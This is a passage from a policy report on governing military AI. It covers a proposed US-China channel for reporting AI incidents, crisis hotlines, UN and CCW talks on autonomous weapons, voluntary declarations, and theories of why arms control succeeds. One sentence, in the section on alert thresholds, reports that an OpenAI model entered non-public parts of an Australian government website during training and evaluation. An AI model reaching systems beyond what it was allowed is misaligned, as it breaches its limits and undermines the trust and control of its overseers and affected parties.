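The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither the Chinese text nor *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua, uses the term. The difference matters if the two sides' terms cover different systems. Bessent has described the channel as a way to report serious incidents that involve a country's "SI models", which suggests advanced general-purpose models and might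 exclude the image-recognition program on a patrol boat. An American official could then sincerely believe that a drone collision fell outside the channel while a Chinese official waited for a message about it.

In its account of the summit, the Chinese government said that the countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". The American text on the dialogue includes neither point. Lonergan compares the point about human control to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. She evaluates the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, so in her view it could succeed just by carrying useful messages. She doesn't regard it as arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification.

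Another result of the summit may matter more for military AI. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry gave few details. If the memorandum covers uncrewed systems, it might be better suited to handling drone incidents than a dialogue that grew out of trade talks.

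It isn't clear whether the exchange due in November took place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a date. News coverage up to early December gives no sign of a meeting or a result, so the channel is best regarded as a plan.

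American experts also disagree about what the dialogue should try to do. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The analyst Paul Triolo prefers a crisis mechanism with red lines for cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ask for too much too soon, and would have technical experts share methods for testing models without trading concessions. Their version has the best chance of surviving a quarrel over Taiwan because neither side would give anything up, but it would do the least to help a captain whose ship is being approached by a drone boat.

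### Red lines and a standing dialogue

Two weeks before the Washington summit, Sisson and Jiang published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

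Sisson's rule is weaker than the pledge on Kahl's list. A president could comply with Sisson's rule and still order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear communications, whereas the pledge would rule out the attack. A military that wants to keep the option may find the weaker rule easier to accept. But a Chinese general who sees his links to missile units fail would be no safer just because a human had ordered the attack.

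Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, such as automated cyber defences reacting to each other. A government could use the line to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because a government will rarely know the cause within the first hour.

A hotline handles one emergency at a time. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, published by the think tank IAPS, sets out a design for a standing body that would do the work needed between emergencies. It would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Incidents with drones and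 other physical systems would go to existing defence channels. These include the maritime consultations set up in 1998, on which the whole design is modelled.

Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something from them. The maritime consultations support this only in part. China cancelled them in August 2022, along with other military talks, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The consultations resumed only in April 2024. The American and Soviet navies seem to have protected their annual meetings better, perhaps because neither government wanted to cancel them as a punishment. A standing AI dialogue would probably need the same protection, since the months after a cancelled meeting may well be the most dangerous.

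### Would anyone answer?

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon tried to arrange a call between the two defence ministers, but China refused. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, cites the refusal as a reason to doubt the existing military hotline. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers have even less freedom to speak for themselves.

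If she is right, new equipment won't help much, because the delay comes from the way decisions move through the Chinese state. But the delay matters less when a hotline is used to notify rather than negotiate, because a notification can be useful before anyone replies. In June 1967, for example, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help the ship, so that the Soviets wouldn't think the aircraft were joining the war.

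Like a stop command, a warning has to arrive in time. Suppose an American agency needs 20 minutes to notice that its cyber defence has disabled a Chinese server, an hour to get permission to admit it, and 40 minutes to reach a Chinese official who can hold back a response. Those two hours would be fast enough if Chinese leaders met to discuss retaliation, but far too slow if software retaliated within seconds. China's centralised system, which leaves calls unanswered, might help here, since officers who wait for the leadership before answering may also wait before they shoot. That advantage disappears if the PLA lets machines respond by themselves.

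A frigate captain who has a minute to decide about an approaching boat needs a radio call from the boat's operator or a signal he already recognises. A hotline between capitals is the wrong tool for that decision, but both governments could use it in the following hours, when they decide what the incident meant.

The receiver also has to believe the message, and an attacker could send the same words. A government can make an honest message more convincing by doing something visible that an attacker wouldn't want to do. If the US Navy reported a software fault and then ordered every similar boat in the area to stop, Chinese ships could confirm that the boats had stopped.

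### What a channel would need

The public statements about the September channel don't specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. A threshold for alerts would be easier to apply if it were based on effects rather than causes, because officials wouldn't have to establish that AI was to blame before sending a message. The two countries could agree to report any uncrewed vessel or aircraft that collides with the other's forces, fires without an order or stops responding to its operator near them, and any program that enters the other's military networks without permission. Agreeing to report network intrusions would be hard, since neither government will want to disclose its own spying.

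The threshold also needs a lower limit. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. It isn't obvious whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing if the website had been Chinese. Duty officers may learn to ignore the alerts if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, the channel will go unused for years and nobody will know how to use it.

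Each side would need staff on duty at all hours with permission to send a first message without asking a minister. China's leadership could approve in advance a short reply that confirmed receipt without committing anyone to anything, which would partly meet Freeman's objection. The two governments would also have to connect the right offices, since a message about a drone boat would have to reach the Pentagon and the PLA. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry handles AI, while responsibility in the US is spread over several agencies, and the September channel came out of talks led by the Treasury.

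Authentication matters more now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. Kahl's agreed checks for voice and text would help. Rivals solved a similar problem with the 1963 hotline, which carried text so that translators had time and no one could misread a tone of voice. Each government prepared the key tapes for encrypting its own messages and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its secret encryption methods.

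Practice may be the easiest requirement to meet. Operators of the first hotline exchanged test messages every hour. American and Chinese staff could do so daily, and twice a year they could work through an invented incident, such as a swarm that crosses a boundary after losing its satellite signal. Sun proposes such joint crisis simulations. The exercises would also show the Americans how long Beijing takes to reply when nothing is at stake. If the channel fails in an exercise, it is unlikely to work in a crisis.

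### Is there a channel with Russia?

The United States and Russia have no publicly known comparable channel for AI incidents. They still have their Cold War agreements and lines of communication, and in 2017 a Russian deputy foreign minister said they could update the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its rules about distance and simulated attacks would make sense for crewless boats, even though it wasn't written with them in mind.

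General-purpose lines can also handle a drone incident if both sides want to talk. On 14 March 2023, about five weeks after the balloon, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The United States was arming Ukraine against Russia, and relations were among the worst since the Cold War. Yet the Russian defence minister and the head of the General Staff spoke to their American counterparts the next day.

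## What have multilateral talks on military AI produced?

Agreements between two countries leave out most of the world, including countries where foreign drones are used in combat. Governments have sought wider rules in three ways, but after more than twelve years these efforts have produced no binding rules on military AI. Talks under a UN weapons convention could produce a treaty, though it would bind only the states that joined it. The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, but states don't have to comply with them. Governments have also issued voluntary declarations, which have no legal force either.

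### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon or danger, such as blinding lasers. The United States, China and Russia are all parties, which is the main reason to negotiate under it.

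The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames the lack of results mainly on the consensus rule, which lets one country block a proposal that all the others accept. It accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting the rule.

Consensus would be hard to reach even if nobody were obstructing. If each of the 128 parties were 99% likely to accept a text, and each decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. Allies don't decide independently, so a text that the military powers liked would have better odds, but a single determined opponent could still block it.

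Many states want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. The ICRC would also limit what other autonomous weapons may target, and where and for how long they may operate. Under such rules, an army could still send a Harpy drone against radars in an empty desert, but it couldn't release a drone to attack soldiers it detects by their body heat.

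A narrower version would ban only weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. Their use is already illegal, so this ban would settle some borderline cases but restrain armies very little. Any substantial restraint would have to come from the regulations, or from wider bans like those the ICRC has proposed.

Even a strong treaty would leave out much of what could start a crisis between great powers. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so, like Directive 3000.09, they exclude Maven, automated cyber defences and early-warning software. They would probably also exclude the patrol boat in the Spratly case, because it aimed a radar but never attacked anything.

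In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). It could be a treaty or a non-binding statement of intent. The group's chairman reported that it had adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

Opinions of the text differ. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the August draft for capturing much of the group's discussion. The final version was heavily watered down, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) found some positive elements in the final version and counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to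 the convention, a majority of the convention's parties. A year earlier, only 42 states had signed a joint statement calling for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The United States had instead suggested a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat.

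Løvold describes how the wording changed. At first, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new proposal mentioned a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That night, the treaty's supporters lowered their demand to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone.

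The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. This is a small step forward, since they had previously been drafting only the elements of an instrument. They will need consensus to finish the text, and again if they want to adopt it as a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

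Løvold is an advocate, and part of his account relies on what delegates said about closed meetings. But Farge also reports that Russia's objections weakened the agreement and that diplomats spent hours overnight on a few words. It is harder to say what would have happened without Russia, because the United States also opposed a binding mandate and Russia's refusal meant it did not have to block one alone.

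### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. Its First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms the result in December. Austria has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the broader resolution on military AI, as a United Nations transcript shows. The table gives the committee's votes and lists which of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) voted against each resolution.

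| Year | Subject | For–against–abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | Russia |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | Russia |
| 2024 | AI in the military domain | 165–2–6 | Russia |
| 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | United States, Russia |
| 2025 | AI in the military domain | 166–5–5 | United States, Russia |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | United States, Russia, Britain, France |

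China abstained on the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons and didn't vote against any of the later texts. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, then began opposing them after Donald Trump returned to office. In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

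These majorities are large partly because the resolutions commit states to little. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons a modest approach that didn't reflect how many states wanted to start negotiations. The military AI resolution of the same year led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

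The nuclear resolution asked for more and got fewer votes. It "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The full Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had made a similar promise in a paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There they said they would keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use.

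These governments' votes against the resolution don't prove that they have abandoned their promise of human control. The resolution covers whole communications systems as well as the decisions made with them. It also treats human control as an interim measure until nuclear weapons are abolished, and nuclear powers seldom let others decide how they should pursue abolition. But by making the promise in their own words and then rejecting it in a UN text, these governments have kept the right to decide what it means.

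The Assembly could also start treaty negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should now prepare for a similar process on autonomous weapons. Great powers could not veto such a treaty but could decline to join it.

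### Summits and declarations

The United States wrote the best-known voluntary text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It announced the declaration in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service life and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Most of this was already American policy under Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon had to change little to endorse it.

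The Netherlands and South Korea started the other series of declarations by founding the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits also led to the commission whose risk classification this report described earlier. The figures for the summits show how many states endorsed each text at the time.

| Text | States | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, 2022 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
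| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

The Hague text was the vaguest of the REAIM documents and the only one that both the United States and China accepted. The Dutch hosts hadn't invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation to Seoul but didn't endorse the blueprint. Two months later, however, Xi joined Biden in affirming the principle of human control over nuclear use.

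Of the 85 countries at the A Coruña talks, 35 signed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, according to Reuters. Its 20 non-binding principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign, so objections to the principles can only partly explain the low number of signatures.

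### What each great power says

The American argument has changed since the Biden administration, whose officials said that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that precise machines might spare civilians, and that voluntary good practice would spread faster than a treaty. The Trump administration has objected to international oversight itself. Explaining its votes in 2025, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Objecting in these terms to a resolution whose main practical result was a three-day meeting makes more sense if Washington expected each meeting to lead to a stronger text.

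Russia has been more consistent. It says that existing law is enough, that states can't regulate weapons they haven't agreed how to define, and that the General Assembly shouldn't duplicate the work of the CCW. But Russia blocked the CCW conference's agenda on the first day, which makes the argument about duplication less persuasive. Jamming in Ukraine also gives Russia a practical reason to refuse limits on drones that work without a pilot.

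China presents itself as a supporter of rules. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to the previous CCW review conference. The paper urged states, and major powers especially, to be prudent, to keep weapons under human control and not to pursue absolute military advantage. It didn't spell out which weapons would be unacceptable. China did that in separate papers to the CCW talks in 2018 and 2022, which listed five traits:

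- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its operation.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as "unacceptable", China's definition covers almost nothing that an army would want. A Harpy is lethal and works without an operator after launch, but it targets radars and doesn't teach itself new behaviour. Ukraine's account of the V2U drone doesn't suggest that it kills indiscriminately or can't be stopped. China could therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons without giving up any drone it is known to have.

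One explanation is that China wants to look responsible and put pressure on the United States while it builds whatever weapons it wants. Another is that it does fear runaway weapons but doesn't want a treaty to preserve American advantages. China's votes fit both explanations, and both could be true. A useful test would be whether China accepted a rule that covered one of its own systems, such as a requirement that an operator approve each target chosen by a combat drone.

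### Do rules work without the leading powers?

Treaties can affect countries that never join them. The standard example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. The number of countries making the mines fell from about 50 to about a dozen. American forces used them extensively in the 1991 Gulf War and have hardly used them since. ICRC (2026) cites landmines and cluster munitions as evidence that treaties can work, along with a CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies had widely deployed them. All three great powers joined the laser protocol, so it isn't an example of a treaty affecting countries outside it.

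A great power can also join a treaty that it did not support at first. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, then joined it in 2020. The United States, by contrast, signed the treaty in 2013 and renounced its signature six years later.

The opposing view is that such rules mostly bind states that were already careful. Comparing members with non-members exaggerates a treaty's effect, since a country with no minefields and no hostile neighbour gives up little by signing. How members behave once a rule becomes a burden is better evidence, and the landmine ban has done badly on that test. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had accepted the ban when their borders seemed safe, all decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

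Voluntary texts are weaker still. In 2023 the United States endorsed testing AI systems throughout their lives, but two years later it halved the staff of its independent testing office. Ukraine signed the A Coruña declaration while it was fielding drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. This does not clearly breach the declaration, because its principles are loose enough to allow it. Voluntary texts may still help officials argue for more testing money, but nobody has measured whether they do.

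Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatize than landmines. When a landmine injures someone, it is clear what caused the injury. After a drone strike, investigators may not be able to tell whether a pilot or the software chose the target. A government that could plausibly deny breaking a norm against autonomous weapons would have less reason to fear being blamed.

A treaty without the great powers would probably help limit proliferation. If a hundred countries refused to make or buy autonomous weapons that target people, fewer companies would build them for export, and armed groups might find them harder to get. The treaty would do much less to reduce the risk of a confrontation between American and Chinese forces, since neither military would have to change anything.

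A treaty might still give some smaller states a say over autonomous weapons stationed on their territory. After Norway, Italy and Spain joined the landmine ban, the United States moved the mines it had stored there. The Philippines, which gives American forces access to several bases and claims part of the Spratlys, has supported binding rules on autonomous weapons. As a treaty member, it could refuse to host them. Compliance would be harder to check than with landmines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse, because an American drone boat might pass inspection in port and then receive an autonomous attack mode by software update at sea.

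## Why has arms control limited some weapons and not others, and what can risk mapping add?

A navy can change a ship's software at sea after inspectors have checked it in port. Governments have found ways to cheat on older kinds of treaty too, yet they have still agreed to limit battleships, long-range missiles and the material for nuclear weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons, however, ended without an agreement. To explain the difference, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that a limit is hard to agree on when inspectors would have to look very closely to detect cheating, and harder still when they would learn other secrets while looking.

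### Enough information, but not too much

States need to see enough of a rival's forces to judge whether it is keeping an agreement, but what they see could also help them in a war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, traces this idea to earlier work by Vaynman and Andrew Coe on why arms control is so rare. Put simply, an agreement with inspections can work only if:

Access needed to catch cheating ≤ access each side can safely grant

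Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect this inequality. One, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the same factories make both versions, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version for military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship needs. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would need much more access to find out what it is for.

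Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated the technology is, the less access a state can safely give inspectors, because they will see more that is unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making armed drones might learn how many military drones the factory could build in a war, or how its best batteries work. By contrast, a visit to a uranium enrichment plant reveals little about the country's tanks.

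### What the study of 24 technologies found

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They counted some technologies more than once because these had changed so much over time, which made 29 cases.

| Kind of technology | Cases | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits, with a wide choice of ways to check them |
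| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some limits, with intrusive inspections for nuclear material |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships and aircraft | Limits, with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the "dead zone") | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems since 1970 | Almost no limits |

Long-range missiles are a good test of why arms control limits some weapons and not others, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from a few well-known sites. American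 analysts could now tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on their first limits.

Arms control for satellites became harder over time. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and in 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. By then armed forces and private companies depended on satellites, so close inspections would have exposed too much. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

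Civilian nuclear plants are also hard to tell from military ones from the outside, because the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to go inside, and governments let them because inspectors learn little there about the rest of the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but didn't mention any wider military risk.

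The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Tanks and combat aircraft are smaller and easier to hide. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspectors to check them but restricted when and where the inspectors could go.

The study is fairly persuasive, though it covers only 29 cases and the two researchers themselves judged how distinguishable each technology was. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those is motor vehicles, which few governments are likely to have wanted to ban. The researchers acknowledge that politics matters too, and the anti-satellite talks took place during some of the worst years of the Cold War.

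Biotechnology is the dead zone's one exception. States banned biological weapons in 1972, but without inspections. The Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. States can therefore reach an agreement in the dead zone, but it may restrain only those that would have held back without one.

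### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". A program's military purpose may be visible only in its code, and a state that let inspectors read the code could expose other weapons and commercial products that use similar algorithms. They suggest that governments manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, but a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

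Their evidence on AI is indirect. They left out technologies that only form part of weapons, improve them or support them, and most military AI fits that description. They explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger than it is, because states have had little to gain from limiting them. Their conclusion about AI is therefore extrapolated from cases such as drones and cyber weapons, which is reasonable because AI is even harder to observe than a drone.

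Vaynman and Volpe use "distinguishability" to mean how easily military uses of a technology can be told apart from civilian ones. Kahl's "double-distinguishability problem" adds the difficulty of telling military platforms that use AI from those that don't. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl also expects AI to spread through almost all military and civilian systems, so the openness needed to check compliance with an agreement could create security weaknesses or the fear of them.

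The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Experts from either country could check such a measurement against a physical standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers can partly work out how a neural network reaches its answers, but not with enough certainty to convince all experts, let alone a suspicious government.

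Physical limits also let inspectors check a sample. If 5% of a large drone fleet carried a forbidden warhead, inspectors who picked 60 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the treaty instead banned a program that the owner could install overnight, inspectors could examine every drone and find nothing.

The difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI varies with the stage of development. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applied distinguishability to foundation models, looking separately at their inputs, their capabilities, the systems that companies build around them, and how those systems are deployed. Military and civilian uses overlap at every stage. For instance, a model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling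 the two apart early on, although the same chips can model the climate or simulate a war.

### What else a limit has needed

States may find a weapon too useful to give up, even if outsiders can easily count it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed arms control attempts from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They concluded that a limit works best when states want it (desirability) and can carry it out (feasibility).

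How much states want to limit a weapon depends mainly on how its military value compares with its perceived horror. In 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but crossbows let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and within a few decades armies all over Europe were using them. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet states have kept their nuclear arsenals and mostly stopped using chemical weapons, because nuclear weapons are much more effective.

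Whether arms control is feasible depends on four things: a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, the ability to comply during a war, a way to check whether others comply, and a small number of states whose agreement is essential. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it covers only lasers meant to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers that dazzle them temporarily. When a weapon is new, a technically specific ban can leave loopholes. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead.

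Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. Fear of retaliation mattered more, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. Germany never used poison gas against countries that could retaliate with it, although it murdered huge numbers of people with gas.

A ban on all military AI would fail most of these tests. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise by nineteenth-century states not to industrialise, and point out that "no AI" isn't as clear as "no gas". A ban on software that launches nuclear weapons by itself would pass more of the tests. It would draw a fairly clear line and need only nine states to agree, and few leaders want to hand over that decision, but outsiders couldn't check compliance. A ban on drones that finish an attack after losing their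 radio link would be harder to achieve, because Russia and Ukraine need them now and many companies can build them.

These conditions are easier to apply after the event than before it. If a state gives up a weapon, a historian can always conclude that it didn't value the weapon very highly. Scharre and Lamberth don't offer a formula for prediction, and they stress how much patience arms control takes. By their count, the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, and some of the resulting treaties collapsed in war.

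### Why states wait

States seldom ban a weapon before anyone has it, though a ban might seem easiest then because nobody would have to give anything up. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, last revised May 2026) attributes this to secrecy. A state that leads in a technology hides its work so that others can't copy it, and its rivals hide theirs, so the leader can't tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use.

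A rival's secrecy can lead a state to refuse a ban that would have benefited it. Suppose each year of a lead is worth 10 units to the leader, and the leader will lose 60 in an arms race once the rival catches up. A leader that expects to stay ahead for ten years expects to gain 100 and lose 60, so it has a good reason to refuse a ban. If the rival is really only three years behind, the leader gains 30 and loses 60, so it would have done better to propose a ban at the start.

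Canfil argues that early limits attract only unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short. The evidence includes a set of early agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. The argument fits military AI quite well. American officials who believe they are winning a race have little interest in limits, and the PLA's procurement notices show what it wants but not how close it is to getting it. Perry World House adds that governments like to keep their options open while they are still learning to use a technology. Early limits may therefore be easiest for uses that no state has adopted and few want.

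### The end of New START

Long-range missiles are in the group of weapons most favourable to arms control, but the United States and Russia let New START, the last treaty limiting theirs, expire in February 2026. The treaty took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the caps.

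Perry World House attributes the failure to extend New START's limits mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries that China's nuclear build-up would leave the American arsenal too small. The missiles were no harder to count than before. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, and saw little agreement on what should follow. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

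Warhead limits are harder to agree on among three countries than between two. If Russia insists on as many warheads as the United States, and the United States insists on as many as Russia and China combined, both demands can be met only if China has none. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted for three nuclear peers.

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (2026) said China had avoided committing itself to three-way nuclear negotiations, which it considers unfair. If the three governments can't agree to limit weapons that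 satellites can count, solving the technical problems of limiting AI won't be enough to get an agreement.

### The case against limiting AI

Some analysts would oppose limits on AI even if they were politically feasible. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would cheat, that limits would help China catch up, and that inspectors would have nothing to count.

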